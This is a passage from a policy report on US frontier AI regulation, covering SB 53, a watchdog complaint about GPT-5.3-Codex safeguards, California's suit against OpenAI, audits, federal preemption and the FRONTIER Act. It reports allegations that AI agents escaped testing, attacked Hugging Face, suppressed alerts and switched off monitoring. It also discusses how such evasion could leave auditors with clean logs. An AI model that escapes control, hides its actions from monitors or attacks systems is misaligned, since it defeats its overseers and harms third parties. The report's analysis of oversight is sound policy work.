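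Whistleblowers can't fully replace inspection. An employee usually sees only one team's work, may misunderstand it, and risks their career by reporting a problem in an industry with few employers. Employees also can't report problems that none of them have noticed.

### The first complaint under SB 53

The first public test of a framework came from outside the company, weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that the "High" rating triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI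 had not put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). It said the model had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified it.

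The Midas Project doubted that the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also replied that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

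The second answer is stronger. A court would hear experts from both sides on the technical question of whether a model has long-range autonomy. The question of when a company may reinterpret its promise is legal, and SB 53 partly answers it by requiring companies to justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. OpenAI should have published a revised framework if it narrowed its promise, but it owed nothing further if it only explained what the text had always meant. A framework binds a company very little if the company can narrow its promises and call the change an explanation.

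SB 53's good-faith exception may give OpenAI only limited protection. It covers reasonable statements a company makes in good faith about its compliance, but does not clearly excuse a company that misread its own framework and so failed to follow it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding against OpenAI appears to have followed, so the complaint remains an allegation. The Midas Project found the apparent mismatch using only two published documents, which shows that outsiders can check a company without special access. It could not have found the mismatch if the framework had been vaguer or the safety report had left out the rating.

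### How California came to sue OpenAI

By then Attorney General Rob Bonta was building up his office's capacity to oversee AI. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) describes a planned AI accountability programme and his investigation of xAI, whose Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, his office used its powers over charitable assets to negotiate concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

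Other states also responded to the attack on Hugging Face. In a multistate letter to OpenAI on 4 August 2026, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) described how the intrusion had happened, relying largely on news reports.

Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. CBS News reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

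The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

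The title page cites two laws that are far older than modern AI, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is the law of public nuisance, which lets a court stop conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

On money alone this looks like an odd choice. The state asks for 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be:

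80 × 2,500 × 2 = 400,000 dollars

A single violation of SB 53 could cost more than that. But California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication to consumers as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger. The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he succeeds, a court could impose the kind of design duty the legislature left out of SB 53.

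The deception claim seems easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what its staff knew. To accept the nuisance claim, the judge would have to decide that the risk to everyone with a computer outweighs the social value of the tests, although the best-known attack hit one company and injured nobody. OpenAI could reply that developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and are expected to under the state's own frontier law. The state would answer that it objects only to the lack of safeguards around the tests.

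OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Every major laboratory has found the problem, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. The suit also bears out the worry that candour invites scrutiny, because it includes the count of 80 incidents that OpenAI gave the state.

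CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has ruled on the dispute. The European Commission could fine a company directly for an incomplete answer to a formal request, whereas California has to persuade a judge first.

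Advocacy groups had filed a wider case four days before the state sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It alleges that several of them were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue, so they too relied on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be harder for these groups than showing that the models misbehaved.

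### Is anyone complying?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection and wrote AB 1405, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and a transparency report. It is much harder to tell whether the company does what those documents describe, and the state had no routine way of finding out.

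Disclosure figures are only indirect evidence of compliance. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters reported findings from a Stanford University group that scores AI companies on transparency. Only three of 13 companies regularly carried out incident reports, and average scores had fallen over the previous year. These results reflect what companies chose to reveal before the law required them to, so they are a useful baseline but don't show who complies now. Even a high score would not prove compliance, because a company can publish a great deal and still shorten its tests.

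The best argument for California's approach is still that disclosure produces the evidence for stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend "trust but verify" on that ground in their Carnegie report of November 2026, but they concede that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Rishi Bommasani, of the Stanford group and a lead author of the 2025 report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

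So far, oversight relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 requires companies to disclose the results of their own assessments, but nobody at Cal OES can repeat those assessments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that without compulsory outside checks, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It also quoted the 2025 report's own view that "transparency alone is insufficient", which that report supported with the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public. The first year fits ARI's prediction quite well. California brought its first big case after a spectacular attack, apparently without using SB 53, and the narrower complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex produced no visible result.

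Compulsory audits would help only if auditors were free to disagree with their clients. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year if it dislikes the report. Working unpaid does not remove the problem, since the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI took no money and still accepted limits on what they could examine. A state could assign auditors itself, or let developers choose them but require developers to explain any dismissal to the regulator. Either rule would make it less risky for an auditor to write a critical report.

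Qualified auditors are harder to find than independent ones. Few people can judge whether a test revealed everything a frontier model can do, and the companies hire many of them. Since finishing work on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This does not make the report's analysis wrong, and Cal OES benefits from having such people. But a future auditor may well be examining a former colleague's work or hoping for a job at the company being audited.

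A developer's monitoring logs could mislead even an able auditor. According to CyberScoop, METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Bonta's complaint states that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If agents did so, an auditor who read only the logs would find a clean record for a period when monitoring was off. Auditors therefore need to test the monitor themselves, for instance by planting forbidden behaviour and checking whether it triggers an alert.

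California might also hesitate to punish Anthropic or OpenAI because it has so much money at stake. The state attracted 366 billion dollars in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to the two companies, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's lawsuit is evidence that the state will not always hesitate, though he acted after the attack had become world news. Routine audits would matter most in cases that never make the news, where an official has to confront a valuable employer over a missed test that has not yet hurt anyone.

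## Will federal law replace the state rules?

A bill before Congress would require the routine outside audits that SB 53 lacks, but it would also stop California from requiring its own. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law is preempted, for instance because a company cannot obey both the state law and the federal one.

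How much a federal law would preempt state rules depends on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor, because states may impose stricter rules only above a floor. For example, if a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could require a report within 24 hours only if the federal rule were a floor. The federal minimum wage is a floor of this kind, so states may set a higher one.

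Congress had passed neither kind of law for frontier models by early December 2026, so the three state laws stand.

### What the president and federal agencies can do

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme.

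An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law. Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, makes this argument on behalf of the states in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). Losing broadband money puts pressure on states, though they could argue that only Congress may attach such a condition to its grants.

The Justice Department's task force can sue a state, but only a court can strike down a state law. x.AI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced the act before any court had decided their suits, so the department's arguments remain largely untested.

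The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, and a judge can disagree with it. The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to SB 53, because there is hardly any federal regulation of catastrophic AI risk that SB 53 could conflict with.

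Informal pressure may have achieved more. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that resembled SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The letter had no legal force, and other objections may have contributed to the bill's failure.

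The administration has also asked companies for safety measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law unless it misleads customers or investors about what it does.

In October the Super Intelligence Force went further and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. But a task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty. A developer that waits a month risks angering the federal government, an important customer and regulator, but the announcement gives officials no power to fine it. Reporting an incident to the federal government also does not replace a report to Cal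 OES.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, comes closest of any bill to replacing the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It came from their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft from June that they split into 11 bills.

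The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. Revenue and spending cover the previous 36 months and include those of affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Public safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use |
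| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The federal bill counts development spending, so it also covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Before its takeover, our invented company had yearly revenue of $300 million, too little for California to require a framework. If it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the federal bill would require one.

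The bill would also regulate the contents of a framework more strictly than the states do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. Compliance auditors could not have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depended on the result.

For the largest developers, the licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could allow a great deal of danger. If a model promised benefits worth $100 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be:

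0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion dollars

On this simple calculation the model passes easily, although few people would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster.

### Incidents and emergency orders

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident omits the injury conditions that make the state definitions so narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would any loss of control. The bill would therefore require a report of the weight theft in our earlier example, which none of the three state laws covers. It would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face too, though neither the bill nor the state laws define "loss of control".

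A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it occurred. This makes it harder to put off reporting by delaying a committee's decision. The bill has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, like California's. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million.

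The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. This would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to halt a model for that reason.

The bill has no whistleblower protections, unlike the June draft described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would rely on auditors and verifiers to find problems that employees might otherwise have reported.

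### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the provision's targets.

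FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would take precedence over new state laws, but the meaning of "new" is open to dispute. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they already exist. A developer would answer that the bill's ban covers enforcing state rules as well as adopting them, and would cite the sponsors' summary. Courts usually give more weight to a statute's wording than to a summary, so Congress should settle the point in the bill's text.

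Section 9(b) also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace the state ones. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, not only the developers in the bill's three tiers. Suppose a frontier developer earned $600 million last year but spent only $500 million on AI over three years. California requires it to publish a framework. The federal bill doesn't, and Section 9(b) would stop California from requiring one. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal duties to its developer.

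States would keep their general laws, such as consumer protection law, and their rules on business use of AI, protection of minors and government purchasing. So California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, and the chatbot laws for children would remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower protections probably would too, because they fall outside the three areas. Governor Newsom's proposal for independent testing looks like outside auditing, which Section 9(b) covers, but a requirement for a working shutdown mechanism might stand.

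The June draft's preemption clause would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 9(b) of the bill as introduced covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Much of the published criticism of a "three-year freeze" therefore concerns the draft rather than the bill.

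### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models.

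A federal floor would not necessarily preserve current state laws. If the bill keeps its 72-hour deadline and broad definition of an incident, California's incident rule would be weaker on both counts, and the federal rule would replace it. The states would mainly gain the freedom to pass stricter laws later, such as the ones Newsom proposed in November.

Someone would also have to decide what "more protective" means. A state might set a stricter reporting deadline than the federal one, such as 48 hours, but use a weaker definition of a reportable incident that covers only injuries. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, a developer might have to follow the state's deadline and the federal definition. If they compared whole laws, the state could lose its stricter deadline because of its weaker definition. The bill could avoid years of litigation by stating which comparison courts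 should make.

### Moran's bill and the November elections

Congress could also set incident-reporting rules in a separate bill. The AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would reportedly give developers seven days to report an incident, though this figure needs checking against the bill's text. That deadline would be shorter than California's but longer than New York's. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and no action since the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June. Moran also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help investigate incidents and write bills.

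Both bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends in early January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but the FRONTIER Act does not appear to have reached the floor by early December.

The elections make a federal law that sets minimum requirements more likely than one that bars states from setting stricter rules. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in practice. To override a veto by Trump, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

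A veto is a real possibility. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House's March framework for legislation also opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds there, but the FRONTIER Act would give an official this kind of rulemaking power.

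Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, and new attorneys general are about to take office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. If these states pass frontier laws, industry will have a stronger argument that state rules differ too much.

### The case for one national standard

Companies and sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue that a developer serving the whole country should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cites laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they may keep. He told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules burden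 smaller businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

His examples come mostly from rules on online services. Frontier laws cover few companies, the smallest of these have the lightest duties, and the three states use the same thresholds. The patchwork of state laws is therefore much worse for a chatbot operator than for a frontier developer. Yet Section 9 would leave in place the state laws on chatbots and children.

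CCIA also puts a figure on preemption. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how much preemption would speed up adoption and how much adoption would raise productivity. If the extra tax revenue were half as large, the saving would fall to:

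561 / 2 + 39 ≈ 320 billion dollars

The figure does not measure what companies now spend on compliance. It also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence for a clause that covers only three kinds of frontier rule. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and Section 9(b) would leave most of them in force.

The better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines and few people are qualified to assess them. One federal office could hire specialists and see every company's incidents, while three state offices would compete for the same staff. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risk.

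### The case for state laws

The states' best evidence is that they have acted and Congress has not. Eleven bills from the June package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state measures. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Public opinion also favors more regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey which found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, think government has done too little.

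Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the state laws from a minimum standard into a federal maximum. Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency but wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. In 2025 he wrote that there was no evidence that companies could not comply with existing laws. He wrote this before SB 53 took effect, but developers have since published frameworks and kept releasing models in California.

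The states' record is weaker on enforcement. California's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Cal OES cannot test a model. These are reasons to replace the state rules with stronger federal ones, as the FRONTIER Act partly would, but not to preempt them first and write the federal rules later, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

None of the three panellists predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year, so companies need to plan for the state deadlines in January 2027 and 2028.

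### Can one compliance programme serve every regime?

Even if federal law barred all stricter state rules, EU law would still apply. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, businesses would also still need inventories of their AI systems, documents from vendors and risk reviews. Much of this work is the same everywhere, so a company can often do it once, to the strictest standard.

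| Task | One rule for all regimes | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Log every uninstructed action that breaks a control, and every near miss | Which events each law requires the company to report |
| First report | Within 24 hours if lives are at risk, otherwise within 48 hours of first awareness, unless cybersecurity law sets an earlier deadline | Recipient, form and follow-up reports |
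| Safety framework | EU risk tiers and safety margins, in the detail New York requires | Each extra promise becomes enforceable in the states |
| Outside checks | One set of test records for all reviewers | EU evaluators test the model; Illinois auditors check whether the company followed its framework |
| Records | Keep incident records for at least five years | Privacy law may require the company to delete personal data in them |

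The strictest reporting deadline is the easiest rule to adopt everywhere, because reporting early breaks no law. A company that counts every deadline from when an engineer first suspects an incident also avoids disputes over what "discovery" means. It will sometimes report before it knows the cause, so it should mark early findings as provisional and correct them later.

Incident definitions are harder to combine. Our company could use the broad federal definition of a control incident in October's voluntary practices as its internal trigger. A lawyer would then check each event against the AI Act, the Code and the state laws. This is more work than sending every event to every authority, but it avoids voluntary reports, which confidentiality rules written for required reports may not protect. As with its release documents, the company should give every authority it reports to the same account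 of the facts.

Companies cannot rely on adopting the strictest rule where duties conflict. For example, New York's limit on chatbot memory conflicts with the state's requirement to detect suicidal thoughts. A company facing this conflict needs guidance from the attorney general or a separate version of its chatbot for New York.

California can already accept a federal standard for incident reports without preemption. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it complies with the state's incident rule for as long as it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53. Companies should check whether the New York and Illinois acts offer an equivalent route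 before relying on a single report.

The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would be a strong candidate for designation by California because they have a broader definition and a shorter deadline. October's federal practices are a weaker candidate because reporting under them is voluntary. If California designated a federal standard, a developer could send one report to the federal government instead of reporting separately to it and the state. California could still withdraw the designation if Congress or an agency later weakened the rule.
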